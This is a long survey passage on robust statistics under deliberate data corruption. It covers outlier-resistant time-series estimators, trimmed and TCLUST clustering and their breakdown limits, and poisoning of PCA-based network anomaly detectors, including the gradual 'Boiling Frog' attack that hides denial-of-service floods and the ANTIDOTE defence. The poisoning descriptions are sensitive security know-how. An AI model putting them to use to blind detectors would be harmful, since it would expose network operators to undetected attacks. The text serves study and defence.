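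For least squares in the AR(1) example, the derivative of the weighted average at ε = 0 is k²(c − φ). With k = 10, this is −80 for scattered false values, −30 for pairs with equal signs and −130 for pairs with opposite signs. Corrupting one value in a thousand therefore lowers the estimate by about 0.08, 0.03 or 0.13, respectively. Because k² has no upper limit, an adversary can make the influence arbitrarily large by using a single pattern and increasing the size of the outliers. Martin and Yohai defined a gross-error sensitivity for time series and used it to compare several estimators. They also showed that a class of estimators based on the autocovariances of the residuals is optimal in a certain sense.

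Like Hampel's function, the influence functional describes only the effect of a vanishingly small amount of contamination. In an example from Muler and colleagues, two of their own estimators have identical influence functions in large samples, but with 10% additive outliers one has several times the error of the other.

The definition of breakdown needed more revision than that of influence. In a long AR(1) series, one isolated false value of enormous size drives the least-squares coefficient to zero, whatever the true coefficient is. Because zero is an ordinary value for the coefficient, the usual definition does not count this as breakdown. Earlier authors therefore specified in advance which values would count as failure. Genton and Lucas (2003), in *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations*, left those values implicit. Their definition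 is essentially that an estimator has broken down when its worst-case value no longer depends on the genuine data. By this test, least squares breaks down with one false value. So does an estimator that always returns the same number, even with no corrupted data, though the older definition would never have counted it as broken.

An adversary who causes breakdown can do more damage than an accident would. Once the false values are large enough to swamp the rest, the least-squares estimate equals their autocorrelation c. Two adjacent false values a and b give ab/(a² + b²), which can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A run of L false values can give anything up to cos(π/(L+1)) in either direction, so nine of them can set the estimated coefficient anywhere between −0.95 and 0.95 in a series of any length. In a long series, however, those nine values would have to be so extremely large that a simple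 plausibility check would stop them. The scattered corruption that lowered the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.13 does not count as breakdown, because the estimate remains one sixth of the true value and so still depends on it, though it would be useless for forecasting.

### Moving averages and bounded propagation

In an autoregression, the damage from a false value ends after p further rows. A moving-average part removes that limit. Consider the model yₜ = eₜ + 0.7eₜ₋₁, in which each value is the current shock plus 0.7 times the previous one. The fitting procedure reconstructs each shock from the one before:

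êₜ = yₜ − 0.7êₜ₋₁.

A false reading that is too high by 10 makes the reconstructed shock, or residual, too high by 10, the next one too low by 7, the next too high by 4.9, and so on indefinitely. If the true shocks have a standard deviation of 1, seven residuals are wrong by more than one standard deviation. With one false reading in every twenty, about a third of all residuals have errors this large, so a method that needs most residuals to be accurate can fail well before half of the readings are false.

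Statisticians first tried to stop an outlier's effect from spreading by using robust filters. A robust filter forecasts each value from cleaned versions of the earlier ones. If a value lies too far from its forecast, the filter replaces it with a closer one before moving on. Muler and colleagues list two drawbacks of estimators that use the filtered residuals. The estimators are biased even on clean data, however large the sample, and their large-sample distribution was unknown, so there were no tests or confidence intervals for them.

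Muler and colleagues' remedy is to compute the residuals from a slightly different model. Any stationary ARMA process can be written as a weighted sum of its current and past shocks, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the past ones. Their bounded-innovation-propagation model is

yₜ = μ + aₜ + Σλᵢσ η(aₜ₋ᵢ/σ),

where the a's are the shocks, σ is their typical size, and η is a function that leaves ordinary shocks unchanged and limits large ones. A large shock has its full effect in its own hour and only a bounded effect afterwards. In the version that Muler and colleagues simulated, η is the identity up to two standard deviations and returns to zero at three, so a shock beyond three has no later effect at all.

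In the AR(1) example with an additive outlier, the bounded model gives residuals of 10, 0 and 0 instead of 10, −8 and 0. It does badly when the shock is genuine. The series 10, 8, 6.4 then gives residuals of 10, 8 and 6.4, because the model does not carry the shock into its later predictions. Muler and colleagues therefore fit both the ordinary and the bounded model and keep whichever fits better by a robust criterion. They proved that on uncontaminated ARMA data the procedure selects the ordinary model once the sample is large enough, so its estimates are consistent and have a known distribution. Each fit is an MM-estimate, which first finds a high-breakdown estimate of the size of the residuals and then uses it in a more precise M-estimate.

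The method was tested on 500 simulated series of 200 values each from an AR(1) model with coefficient 0.5. In the contaminated runs, every tenth value had an additive outlier of 4 or 6. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated coefficient.

| Estimator | No outliers | Size 4 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Detecting outliers beyond 3 standard deviations and correcting for them | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
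| MM-estimate with ordinary residuals | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Estimate with a robust filter | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| MM-estimate with bounded propagation | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

With 10% of values corrupted, the MM-estimate with ordinary residuals does little better than maximum likelihood, even though it is a high-breakdown method. Bounding the propagation of outliers' effects removes most of the error. The bounded method makes a larger error with outliers of size 4 than of size 6, because smaller outliers are harder to tell from ordinary shocks, so an attacker would prefer them. Results for a moving-average model were similar, with errors at size 6 of 0.46 for maximum likelihood and 0.08 for the bounded method.

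On one real series, detecting and correcting outliers worked worse than ignoring them. Muler and colleagues fitted an AR(2) model to seven years of monthly data on residential telephone extensions, after subtracting from each value the one twelve months earlier. Maximum likelihood gave coefficients of 0.48 and −0.17, the bounded method gave 0.42 and 0.36, and the procedure that detects and corrects outliers gave 1.14 and −0.74. That procedure's typical residual was 1.86, the largest of the five methods compared, against 1.70 for maximum likelihood and 1.24 for the bounded method.

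Muler and colleagues measured the method's robustness with maximum bias curves, which plot the worst error against the share of outliers. With ordinary residuals, the AR(1) estimate falls to zero once the share passes a threshold, which is breakdown in Genton and Lucas's sense. For a moving average, the threshold is zero. The bounded estimator did not collapse this way. Its worst error even shrank at very high shares, because randomly placed outliers then fall next to each other more often, and adjacent outliers of equal sign raise the correlation of the series.

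That explanation also reveals a limitation of the curves, which take the worst case over the size of the outliers but assume their positions are random. An adversary would choose the positions too, knowing that neighbouring outliers behave differently from scattered ones. The "maximum" in the curves therefore applies only to outliers that fall at random.

Muma and Zoubir (2016), in *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation*, kept the bounded model but replaced the two-stage MM-estimate with a fit that minimizes a single robust measure of residual size, the τ-scale. They could then build up an autoregression one lag at a time, avoiding the search for a good starting point that makes the 2009 method awkward for models with more than two coefficients. For an AR(1) model with isolated additive outliers, they found a lower gross-error sensitivity than that of the estimators in Martin and Yohai's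 comparison.

Their simulations used larger models than earlier work had. In an AR(4) series of 75 values, they placed a patch of 20 consecutive false values that were no more variable than the genuine series. Deleting values beyond three robust standard deviations and then applying maximum likelihood worked well only on clean data, and the bounded estimators did better than the filtered one. With an ARMA(4,4) model and 1,000 values, the bounded methods still worked well with as many as 40% of the values corrupted. Simple deletion did surprisingly well up to 25%, because the outliers were large enough for the rule to find. In an AR(1) model with coefficient 0.5, the new estimator could return zero once outliers reached 38% of the values, although this happened in a minority of runs.

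The bounded model also cleans the latest readings before using them in a forecast. In the warehouse example, the AR(1) model fitted to uncorrupted readings predicted about 23.1 degrees for the tenth hour. When the false reading of 73 arrives, the cleaning step replaces it with 23.1, and the next forecast is 22.4 rather than 61. The forecast would also be 22.4 if a real fire had caused the reading. Cleaning does not stop an intruder who writes 26.4 to obtain a forecast of 25 degrees, because that reading is only 3.3 degrees above the prediction, about 1.6 times the typical shock, and η does not change errors of that size.

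### Deleting the corrupted points does not repair the fit

All these methods work without knowing which values are false. Yang and Sandberg (2026), in *Subsample-Based Estimation under Dynamic Contamination*, proved that dropping the false values and fitting the model to the rest generally fails, even when one knows exactly where they are.

Methods such as least trimmed squares choose a set of time points and fit the model only to the residuals at those points. Dropping a corrupted hour removes its own residual, but the following residuals stay in, and the fitting procedure still computes them from the false value. In the series 0, 10, 0, 0, an AR(1) model with coefficient 0.8 has a residual of 10 at the second hour and −8 at the third. Deleting the second hour removes only the first of these residuals.

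Such deletion achieves little in the AR(1) example with scattered corruption. After the analyst drops every row with a false target, about one row in twenty still has a false predictor. The covariance between targets and predictors is still 0.8 and the variance of the predictors is still about 6, so the estimate stays near 0.13 and converges there as the sample grows.

Yang and Sandberg show that an additive outlier of size ζ changes the residual j steps later by exactly πⱼζ, where πⱼ is the weight the model gives the observation from j steps earlier when it computes a residual. They call the stretch of affected residuals a residual patch, and the stretch of affected observations a level patch. They classify the patch lengths for a single outlier as follows.

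| Model | Additive: observations | Additive: residuals | Innovation: observations | Innovation: residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(p) | One | Up to p+1 | All later ones | One |
| Moving average | One | All later ones | One | All later ones |
| ARMA | One | All later ones | All later ones | All later ones |

The last column depends on the definition of an innovation outlier. Yang and Sandberg let the outlier pass through the autoregressive part of the model but not the moving-average part. Muler and colleagues define it as an unusually large shock in a perfectly observed process. Under this definition, such a shock passes through both parts and affects a single residual in every model. The definitions agree for additive outliers, the kind that a forger creates.

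The remedy is patch removal, which excludes the next κ points along with each time point that the analyst excludes. In a pure autoregression of order p, setting κ = p removes the whole patch of corrupted residuals, and the remaining residuals are exactly those of the uncorrupted series. With a moving-average part, the patch never ends, but the weights πⱼ shrink geometrically, so a large enough κ leaves only negligible corruption.

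Yang and Sandberg prove that, under their conditions, patch removal makes no difference to the estimate in large samples when the data are clean, and restores consistent estimates when they are not. Some of the conditions are technical requirements on the fit, such as a single well-defined optimum. Others restrict the corruption:

- Fewer than half of the points may be corrupt, and the initial screening must, in large samples, exclude every one of them. It may also exclude honest points.
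- The product αT · M · R^κ must tend to zero, where α is the share of points that the screening excludes, T is the length of the series, M is the largest outlier, and R < 1 is the rate at which the weights shrink. A pure autoregression with κ = p doesn't need this condition.
- Removing the patches must not noticeably change the fitting criterion on clean data. The simplest way to ensure this is for ακ to tend to zero, which means that corruption becomes rarer as the series grows.

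These demands can conflict. Suppose 50 of 1,000 values have outliers of size 100 and the weights shrink by a factor of 0.7 per step. Bringing the product 50 × 100 × 0.7^κ below 1 takes κ = 24. Removing 25 points for each outlier could then mean removing 1,250 points, more than the series has. If the outliers were placed randomly, the removed patches would overlap and about 28% of the series would be left, but an adversary could space the outliers evenly so that no data remained to fit.

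The simulations used pairs of related series, and each fit started from the true coefficients and excluded exactly the corrupted points. In the autoregression with 500 time points and outliers of size 10 at 5% of them, deleting only the outliers left a total bias of 0.71. The coefficients have a combined size of 1.03 on the same scale, so most of the dependence was missing from the estimate. Removing one more point after each outlier cut the bias to 0.004. Innovation outliers did no harm in this model. Recovery was slower with moving averages, as shown by the total bias at different values of κ for 500 time points.

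| Model and additive outliers | κ = 0 | κ = 2 | κ = 5 | κ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, 5% of size 10 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Moving average, 10% of size 100 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| ARMA, 5% of size 10 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| ARMA, 10% of size 100 | 1.38 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Doubling the length of the moving-average series to 1,000 left the bias almost unchanged, as expected from an inconsistent estimator. Patch removal made estimates on clean data moderately less accurate. At the 10% level with κ = 9, the typical error in the moving-average coefficients rose from about 0.06 to 0.09.

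The result is less surprising for a pure autoregression, where patch removal amounts to deleting all p+1 rows that contain the false value. An analyst who treats the data as regression rows would do that anyway. The theorem doesn't cover an older family of methods, described by Muma and Zoubir, that reject outliers and then pass the series to an estimator designed for missing values. Such an estimator never uses the false value, so no patch arises, even with a moving average. Yang and Sandberg's simulations don't include an estimator of this kind, and their proof applies to methods that drop residuals but leave the false value in the data, as least trimmed squares and its relatives do.

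In practice the analyst must also find the false values and choose κ. The right κ depends on the order of the model, which is hard to determine from corrupted data. Yang and Sandberg suggest trying several combinations of κ and order, and repeating the fit, the screening and the patch removal until the selected points stop changing. They applied this to three years of daily flow in two Icelandic rivers. An ordinary fit gave the previous day's flow in the larger river a coefficient of 0.16 in predicting the smaller river's flow, while both robust fits put it near zero. Nobody knows the true coefficients, so the example can't show which fit is right. The flagged days looked more like innovation outliers than false readings. Flow often returned to normal gradually afterwards, and some of the days may have been real floods.

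An adversary can attack the screening condition by keeping the false values moderate enough to pass, and a single undetected value lets its whole patch through. Even perfect screening can fail under strong contamination, because the guarantee assumes that the uncorrupted points left after screening would give a consistent estimate by themselves. An intruder who reads the series first can overwrite the hours in which a high value followed a high value, and an estimate from the remaining hours will then understate how strongly the series persists.

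## Clustering with outliers, 1997–2026

*Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means* (García-Escudero and Gordaliza, 1999) showed that using the loss function of a robust M-estimator in k-means does not make the clustering robust. It was natural to hope that it would, because each centre in k-means is a mean. One such change replaces squared distances with plain distances, which gives k-medians, or partitioning around medoids (PAM) if each centre must be one of the data points.

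Take 50 points at 0 and 50 at 10, with k = 2, and add one outlier at x. If the outlier joins the points at 10, it draws their centre slightly toward itself, and the total squared distance is

(50/51)(x − 10)².

If the outlier gets a centre to itself, the two real groups must share a centre at 5, and the sum of squared distances is 100 × 5² = 2,500. This solution has the lower sum once x exceeds about 60.5, so beyond that value one false point among 101 merges the two real clusters.

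With plain distances, the two costs are x − 10 and 500, so the clusters merge when the outlier is beyond 510 instead of 60.5. With Huber's loss, which is linear beyond 1.14, they merge when it is beyond about 454. Both losses limit the outlier's influence on a centre, but the outlier's cost still grows with distance until giving it its own centre lowers the total cost.

The influence function does not reveal that outliers can make a method merge two clusters, because it measures the effect of a vanishing share of outliers, which is never enough to cause a merge. *Robustness and Outliers*, a handbook chapter by García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, notes that partitioning around medoids (PAM) has a bounded influence function but the lowest possible breakdown point.

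### Trimmed k-means and TCLUST

What does work is leaving points out, as least trimmed squares does in regression. In one dimension an analyst can cut off the largest and smallest values, but data with several columns have no such order, and some harmful points lie between the clusters rather than outside them. Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán (1997), in *Trimmed k-means*, therefore let the data determine what to trim. The analyst sets a share α, and the method looks for the k centres and the set of n(1−α) points that together give the smallest sum of squared distances. The usual algorithm runs as follows:

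1. Pick k random starting centres.
2. Keep the n(1−α) points that lie closest to their nearest centre, and set the others aside.
3. Assign each kept point to its nearest centre, and move each centre to the mean of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.
5. Start again from other random centres, and keep the solution with the smallest sum.

A point set aside in one round can return in the next. In the example, setting α = 5% removes five of the 101 points, the outlier and four genuine ones. The centres stay at 0 and 10 however far away the outlier lies.

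Trimmed k-means still looks for round clusters of similar size, as k-means does. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues (2008), in *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis*, introduced TCLUST to drop that restriction. It gives each cluster j a weight πⱼ, a mean mⱼ and a covariance matrix Sⱼ, and maximises

Σⱼ Σᵢ log[πⱼ f(xᵢ; mⱼ, Sⱼ)]

over the kept points xᵢ in each cluster, where f is the normal density. Without a further constraint, a cluster could close in on a single point, shrink its covariance matrix toward zero and drive the sum to infinity. TCLUST therefore limits the ratio between the largest and the smallest eigenvalue of all the covariance matrices to a constant c. An eigenvalue is the variance along one of a cluster's main directions, so c = 1 forces round clusters of equal spread, and a large c allows long, thin ones next to wide ones.

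The algorithm resembles the one for trimmed k-means. It scores each point by its highest value of πⱼ f over the clusters, sets aside the fraction α of points with the lowest scores, and assigns each remaining point to the cluster that gave its score. It then recomputes the weights, means and covariance matrices, adjusts any eigenvalues that violate the constraint, and repeats.

García-Escudero and colleagues tested trimmed k-means and TCLUST on simulated data with three normal clusters and 10% of the points scattered uniformly outside them. They gave both methods the correct number of clusters and set them to trim exactly 10% of the points. With round clusters in two dimensions, trimmed k-means misclassified 1.1% of the points and TCLUST 1.2%. With overlapping clusters of very different spreads, trimmed k-means misclassified 12.9% and TCLUST 4.3%.

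In practice the analyst has to supply α and k. *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering* (2023) points out that the same observations can count as outliers or as a very small or very scattered cluster. In the handbook chapter's example of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes, TCLUST with two clusters and α = 8% roughly separated genuine from forged notes, but 15 of the 16 notes it trimmed were forgeries with a distinct pattern. An investigator would probably want those 15 as a third cluster.

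TCLUST also becomes hard to fit when there are many columns, since with 100 columns each cluster's covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries. *Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions* (2026) proposes a compromise between TCLUST and a trimmed method that fits a subspace to each cluster.

### Breakdown depends on the data

García-Escudero and Gordaliza found that whether trimming a share α of the data protects against a share α of false points depends on how well the genuine points separate into k clusters.

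Suppose ten values consist of five zeros and 100, 210, 330, 460 and 600. An analyst runs trimmed k-means with k = 2 and trims three points. An adversary replaces 460 and 600 with two values of one million. The best solution now puts one centre at 0 and the other at one million, trims 100, 210 and 330, and has a sum of squares of zero. Two false points have moved a centre to one million, even though the method could discard three, because the data had only one real cluster and the adversary could take over the second centre. Gallegos and Ritter used a similar construction to break a related trimmed method in *A robust method for cluster analysis* (2005).

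They responded by measuring breakdown only on data sets that meet a separation condition. On such data, the breakdown point of the trimmed methods approaches α in large samples, while that of the untrimmed methods stays at zero. Ruwet, García-Escudero and colleagues proved the corresponding result for TCLUST in *On the breakdown behavior of the TCLUST clustering procedure*. An analyst can't be sure that unlabelled data meet the condition before clustering them, especially if someone has tampered with them.

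Even when clusters are well separated, the size of the smallest one limits how many outliers the method can withstand. If the data contain the 50 points at 0, the 50 at 10 and a third group of eight genuine points scattered slightly around 20, then with k = 3 an adversary can move the third centre to 1,000 by adding eight identical points there. With α = 10%, the method trims 11 of the 116 points, enough to discard either group of eight. It discards the genuine group because the identical points add nothing to the sum of squares when a centre is placed on them.

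The handbook chapter states that no clustering method can have a breakdown point above the smallest cluster's share of the data if the adversary adds points, or above half that share if the adversary replaces them. Under strong contamination, an adversary who can replace 5% of the data can therefore threaten any cluster that makes up 10% of it. The corresponding limit for a single centre is one half.

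Corrupting single cells is more harmful than it appears from these row counts. With five sensors, an adversary who falsifies 5% of each sensor's readings, never two in the same hour, spoils 25% of the rows. Puchhammer, Wilms and Filzmoser (2026), in *Outlier-Robust Multi-Group Gaussian Mixture Modeling with Flexible Group Reassignment*, extended breakdown theory for clusters to corrupted cells. Their method treats a suspicious cell as missing and uses the rest of its row. It may flag up to 25% of the cells in each column of each group. Unlike the methods above, it needs an initial grouping from an expert or from the context.

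### When a partition has failed

In clustering, an estimate that goes to infinity has not always failed, although it counts as a failure under the breakdown point. Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, argues that a distant group of added points may be a legitimate cluster, and that a centre that moves there is correctly placed. Two of the original clusters merge to free that centre, but the analyst loses little if they were nearly indistinguishable.

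The definition also overlooks real failures. With k = 2 and 51 points at 0, 50 at 10 and 50 at 20, the best solution merges the groups at 10 and 20, giving a sum of squared distances to the centres of 2,500. Merging the groups at 0 and 10 gives 2,525. If an adversary adds two points at 20, the sums become 2,549 and 2,525, so the method merges the groups at 0 and 10 instead. The points at 10, a third of the data, are now grouped with those at 0, but the centres only move from 0 and 15 to about 5 and 20. Trimming 5% doesn't prevent the switch, because the added points are identical to genuine ones.

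Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, therefore judged a clustering by which points stay together. The measure compares an original cluster C with a cluster D from the new solution, ignoring the added points in D, by their Jaccard similarity:

γ(C, D) = |C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|,

the number of points in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. C has dissolved if no new cluster has a similarity above ½ with it. The dissolution point of C is the smallest share of added points that can bring this about. Each cluster has its own, so one cluster in a data set can be fragile and another stable.

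When the outlier beyond 60.5 merged the two groups of 50, each had a similarity of 50/100 with the merged cluster, so both dissolved. If the groups had contained 60 and 40 points, the larger would have survived, with a similarity of 0.6, and the smaller would have dissolved.

Hennig's second criterion, isolation robustness, requires that a limited number of added points cannot make a method merge clusters across an arbitrarily wide gap. No method with a fixed number of clusters meets it. In the example with three groups, the same two points cause the same switch if the groups lie 10,000 apart instead of 10, because k = 2 forces the method to merge two of them at any distance.

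### Letting the data choose the number of clusters

A method that can add clusters can give a distant outlier its own cluster without taking one from the other points. Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, analysed this for mixture models, which treat each point as a draw from one of several distributions and estimate their weights, centres and spreads. If the number of normal components is fixed, r added points can ruin r of them. Two popular remedies are to replace the normal distributions with heavier-tailed t-distributions and to add a uniform "noise" component over the range of the data, but neither does much better against extreme outliers.

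If the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) chooses the number of components, however, a sufficiently distant outlier becomes a component of its own and the others stay where they were, even in a plain normal mixture. BIC subtracts log n for each parameter, and an additional normal component for a single column of data has three parameters, so the penalty for 101 points is about 13.8. Giving such an outlier its own component always improves the fit by more than that. To destroy a component, an adversary must instead add points among the existing clusters until BIC selects fewer components.

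This protection has drawbacks. Scattered outliers may need many small clusters, which are tedious to interpret. Hennig (2023) adds that BIC splits real clusters that aren't exactly normal, and does so more as the sample grows. The protection also depends on the rule used to choose the number of clusters. The average silhouette width, a common rule based on how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the next, is not isolation robust.

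Hierarchical clustering involves the same choice. Cutting the tree at a fixed number of clusters is fragile, while cutting it at a fixed height isolates outliers safely. Single linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their nearest members. With a cut at height 2, g added points can't join groups separated by a gap wider than 2(g+1), which satisfies the definition of isolation robustness. However, four points at 2, 4, 6 and 8 are enough to join the groups at 0 and 10, and later attackers added such points deliberately.

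### Giving small losses more weight

Maurer, Paudice and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization*, extended trimming from clustering to other kinds of unsupervised learning. In their framework a model S is a set, such as k centres or a k-dimensional subspace, and a point's loss is its squared distance from the nearest part of S. The first choice gives k-means and the second a form of PCA. The method sorts the losses from smallest to largest and minimises

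(1/n) Σᵢ W(i/n) d₍ᵢ₎,

where d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest loss and W is a weight that never increases and is zero beyond a chosen share ζ. If W is constant up to ζ, the method for centres is trimmed k-means with α = 1 − ζ. A gradual W avoids the abrupt cut-off.

The algorithm alternates between ranking the losses and refitting the model with the resulting weights. For clustering, the refit takes weighted means, and for subspaces it takes the leading eigenvectors of a weighted matrix of products. No step increases the objective, but the result may be a local optimum. Maurer and colleagues proved that finding the global optimum is NP-hard even for a single centre, so no efficient exact algorithm is likely to exist. Theoretical computer scientists have since found different methods that run in polynomial time for some corrupted mixtures of normal distributions.

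Their main theorem bounds the model's error on clean data after training on a mixture in which a share ε is corrupt. It assumes that some good model S₀ fits the clean data closely and that no bad model fits the observed data nearly as closely. Formally, let F_S(r) be the share of the observed data with loss at most r under model S, and F*_S(r) the same share for the clean data. There must be a tolerance δ, a radius r* and a constant β < 1 − ε such that every model whose average clean loss exceeds that of S₀ by more than δ satisfies

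F_S(r) < β F*_{S₀}(r) for all r ≤ r*.

If W is zero from ζ = F_{S₀}(r*) onward, the model that minimises the weighted loss has an average clean loss at most δ above that of S₀. With a finite sample, the error in estimating the weighted loss shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/√n.

In one experiment, Maurer and colleagues added 100 widely scattered points to 300 points from three tight clusters. With ζ = 0.75, their method recovered all three centres. Ordinary k-means placed one centre between two clusters and another among the outliers, with or without a prior filter to remove points far from the bulk of the data. Without outliers but with k wrongly set to 2, their method recovered two of the three centres, while ordinary k-means merged two clusters.

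They also used images of clothing, with 1,000 sneakers and 1,000 pairs of trousers as the clean data and 2,000 images of other items as outliers. The method had a lower error than the filter on clean test images at every ζ they tried from 0.4 to 1, and it did better at fitting a two-dimensional subspace. The outliers came from eight classes, so they didn't concentrate around any one wrong model.

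### False points inside the normal range

An adversary has no reason to scatter the false points. Maurer and colleagues contrast their assumption with work on worst-case perturbations, which includes distributionally robust versions of k-means. The eight identical points at 1,000 violate the assumption because a model with a centre there fits them perfectly and misses a genuine cluster. A plausibility check might catch the value 1,000, but the attack works equally well with an ordinary-looking value such as 15.

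An adversary can also place false points inside the clusters. For example, two equally large normal clusters might lie far apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, while the adversary places a tenth of the data 1.9 standard deviations to the right of the two true centres, half at each. About 6% of genuine points lie at least that far from their centre, so no outlier rule could reasonably flag that position. Trimmed k-means with α set to exactly 10% keeps every false point and discards genuine ones, about four fifths of them from the left-hand sides of the clusters. In a large sample, both estimated centres end up 0.31 standard deviations too far right.

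Trimming makes the error worse in this example, even though the analyst knew the exact share of false points. Ordinary k-means, which trims nothing, would be off by only 0.19, and the median of each cluster by 0.14. The damage is limited, since the genuine points' average squared distance from their centres rises by about 10%, and the theorem allows an error of that size if δ is large enough.

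## Poisoned anomaly detectors built on PCA and centroids, 2008–2020

In 2004 Lakhina and colleagues proposed using PCA to find sudden floods of traffic in a large computer network. Their detector learns what normal traffic looks like from recent measurements, on the assumption that these contain nothing malicious. By 2007 researchers knew that an accidental routing outage could distort what it learned. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed that an adversary could do this deliberately by sending extra traffic during training, and so hide a later attack.

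The attack that followed the poisoning in their experiments was a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) class this kind of poisoning as an integrity attack.

### How added variance hides a flood

A backbone network carries traffic between sites where customers' data enter and leave. The traffic from one site to another is called a flow. Operators can easily measure the total volume on each link, but many flows share a link, so a flood in one flow may not stand out in any one link's total.

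The detector therefore examines all the links together. Let x be the list of link volumes in one five-minute slot, c the average of these lists over the training week, and V a matrix whose columns are the first K principal directions. These directions span the normal subspace. The part of x − c that lies outside it is the residual,

r = (I − VVᵀ)(x − c).

The detector flags the slot if the squared length of the residual r exceeds a threshold. On Abilene, the American research network in the Berkeley experiments, four directions captured most of the variance in 54 link measurements. A flood in one flow usually pushes x out of the subspace spanned by these directions and makes r large.

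PCA selects directions by variance alone, and anyone who can send traffic can increase that variance. Suppose two unrelated flows use separate links, and the detector keeps a single direction. The first flow has a variance of 30. The second, which the attacker plans to flood, alternates between volumes of 5 and 15, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 25. PCA selects the first link as the normal direction, so a flood on the second link goes entirely into the residual.

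Now the adversary adds 2 units to the second flow in half of the slots, which raises its mean by 10%. If the adversary picks the slots at random, the variance rises only to 26 and the detector is unaffected. If it picks the busy slots, the volume alternates between 5 and 17 and the variance rises to 36. The normal direction then switches to the second link, so a flood there leaves no residual. Flows in a real network share links, so the normal subspace usually turns only partway toward the target.

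### Missed floods on the Abilene network

The Berkeley group tested the detector on August 2004 traffic among Abilene's 12 sites, with 144 flows and 2,016 five-minute slots a week. For each flow, they added traffic to one week of data, trained the detector on that week, and then simulated a flood on the same flow in each slot of the following week. The detector did particularly well on clean data from these two weeks.

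The adversary could add traffic but could not delay or remove anyone else's. The group compared three adversaries who knew different amounts about the network. The least informed added traffic at random. The second saw the volume on the link where its own traffic entered, and added more when that link was busy. The third knew all the traffic on the network, including future traffic, and could add traffic anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but the third case shows roughly how much damage added variance can do.

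After training on clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When poisoning raised the mean traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods from the adversary who saw one link and 38% from the one who saw the whole network. Adding traffic at random did the least harm. With about 30% more traffic, the adversary who saw the whole network could hide 90% of floods, although operators would probably notice an increase that large. The group's first published figures, from 2008, were slightly lower, with 24% of floods missed at 10% more traffic and 8% at 4% more.

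Seeing the whole network helped the adversary less than one might expect. Its best strategy was to add traffic only along the flow it meant to flood, even though it could also disturb the largest flows, which have the most influence on the principal directions. An adversary with access to a single link can add traffic in much the same way.

Changing the detector's settings did not solve the problem. With 20% more traffic, the detector was close to random guessing at every threshold, so lowering the threshold would have caught more floods only by flagging a similar share of normal slots. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried keeping more principal components, but this did not help because a larger normal subspace leaves more directions in which a flood produces no residual.

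### Why slow poisoning passes the weekly screening

Normal traffic drifts, so operators retrain the detector, for example every week. A careful operator would first screen the new data with the current model and discard any time slots it flags. In a gradual attack, which the Berkeley group named "Boiling Frog", the adversary starts with a little extra traffic and increases it each week.

The screening compares this week's traffic with a model that has already learned from last week's poisoned traffic. Only the increase since then stands out, and if the increase is small, most of the added traffic passes. The next model learns from the larger amount, so the attacker can increase it again. A fixed model from before the attack would screen better, but it could not adapt to genuine changes in traffic.

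When poisoning raised the average traffic on the attacked links by 5% a week, the detector missed about 50% of floods after three weeks. Poisoning confined to a single week had to raise traffic by about 18% to achieve the same result. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes this as a trade-off between how long the poisoning lasts and how much traffic it requires.

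At growth rates of 1 to 5% a week, the screening removed only about 5% of the added traffic. At 15% a week it removed more at first, but the detector still missed over 70% of floods after three weeks. After a month the model was so distorted that the screening removed no larger a share than it had in the slower attacks.

These multi-week results come from simulated traffic with no long-term drift. The real six-month record varied so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. The simulation therefore favoured the detector, because real drift makes a gradual attack harder to recognise.

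### ANTIDOTE

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence based on robust statistics. It keeps the overall design of the PCA detector but replaces the three quantities that the detector estimates from training data.

Instead of the mean, it uses the spatial median as the centre, which is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the data.

PCA's first direction is the unit vector v that maximises the standard deviation of the projections vᵀ(x − c). To find the normal subspace, ANTIDOTE instead maximises their median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread with a breakdown point of one half. Statisticians call this kind of search projection pursuit. No formula gives the best direction, so an algorithm called PCA-Grid rotates a candidate toward each coordinate axis in turn, trying a grid of angles and narrowing the range with each pass. After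 finding a direction, it removes that component from the data and searches for the next.

The third part ANTIDOTE replaces is the alarm threshold. The original threshold assumes normally distributed residuals, but extreme residuals were more common in the Abilene data than a normal distribution predicts. ANTIDOTE instead sets the threshold from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and fits that distribution using the median and the MAD of the squared residuals. Without this change, the threshold would have been far too low for the robust subspace, and the detector would have flagged much of the normal traffic.

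If traffic along the target flow is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary adds 10 units in one slot out of ten, the standard deviation rises to 3.2, while the scaled MAD rises only to about 1.15. With the MAD, the added traffic can therefore turn the subspace much less.

On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the PCA detector. When the adversary who saw one link poisoned the data, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA at any volume of added traffic. With as little as 5% more traffic, it separated floods from normal slots better than PCA on average across flows, and the gap widened as the volume grew. PCA remained slightly ahead on a few flows, but both detectors were nearly perfect on those flows.

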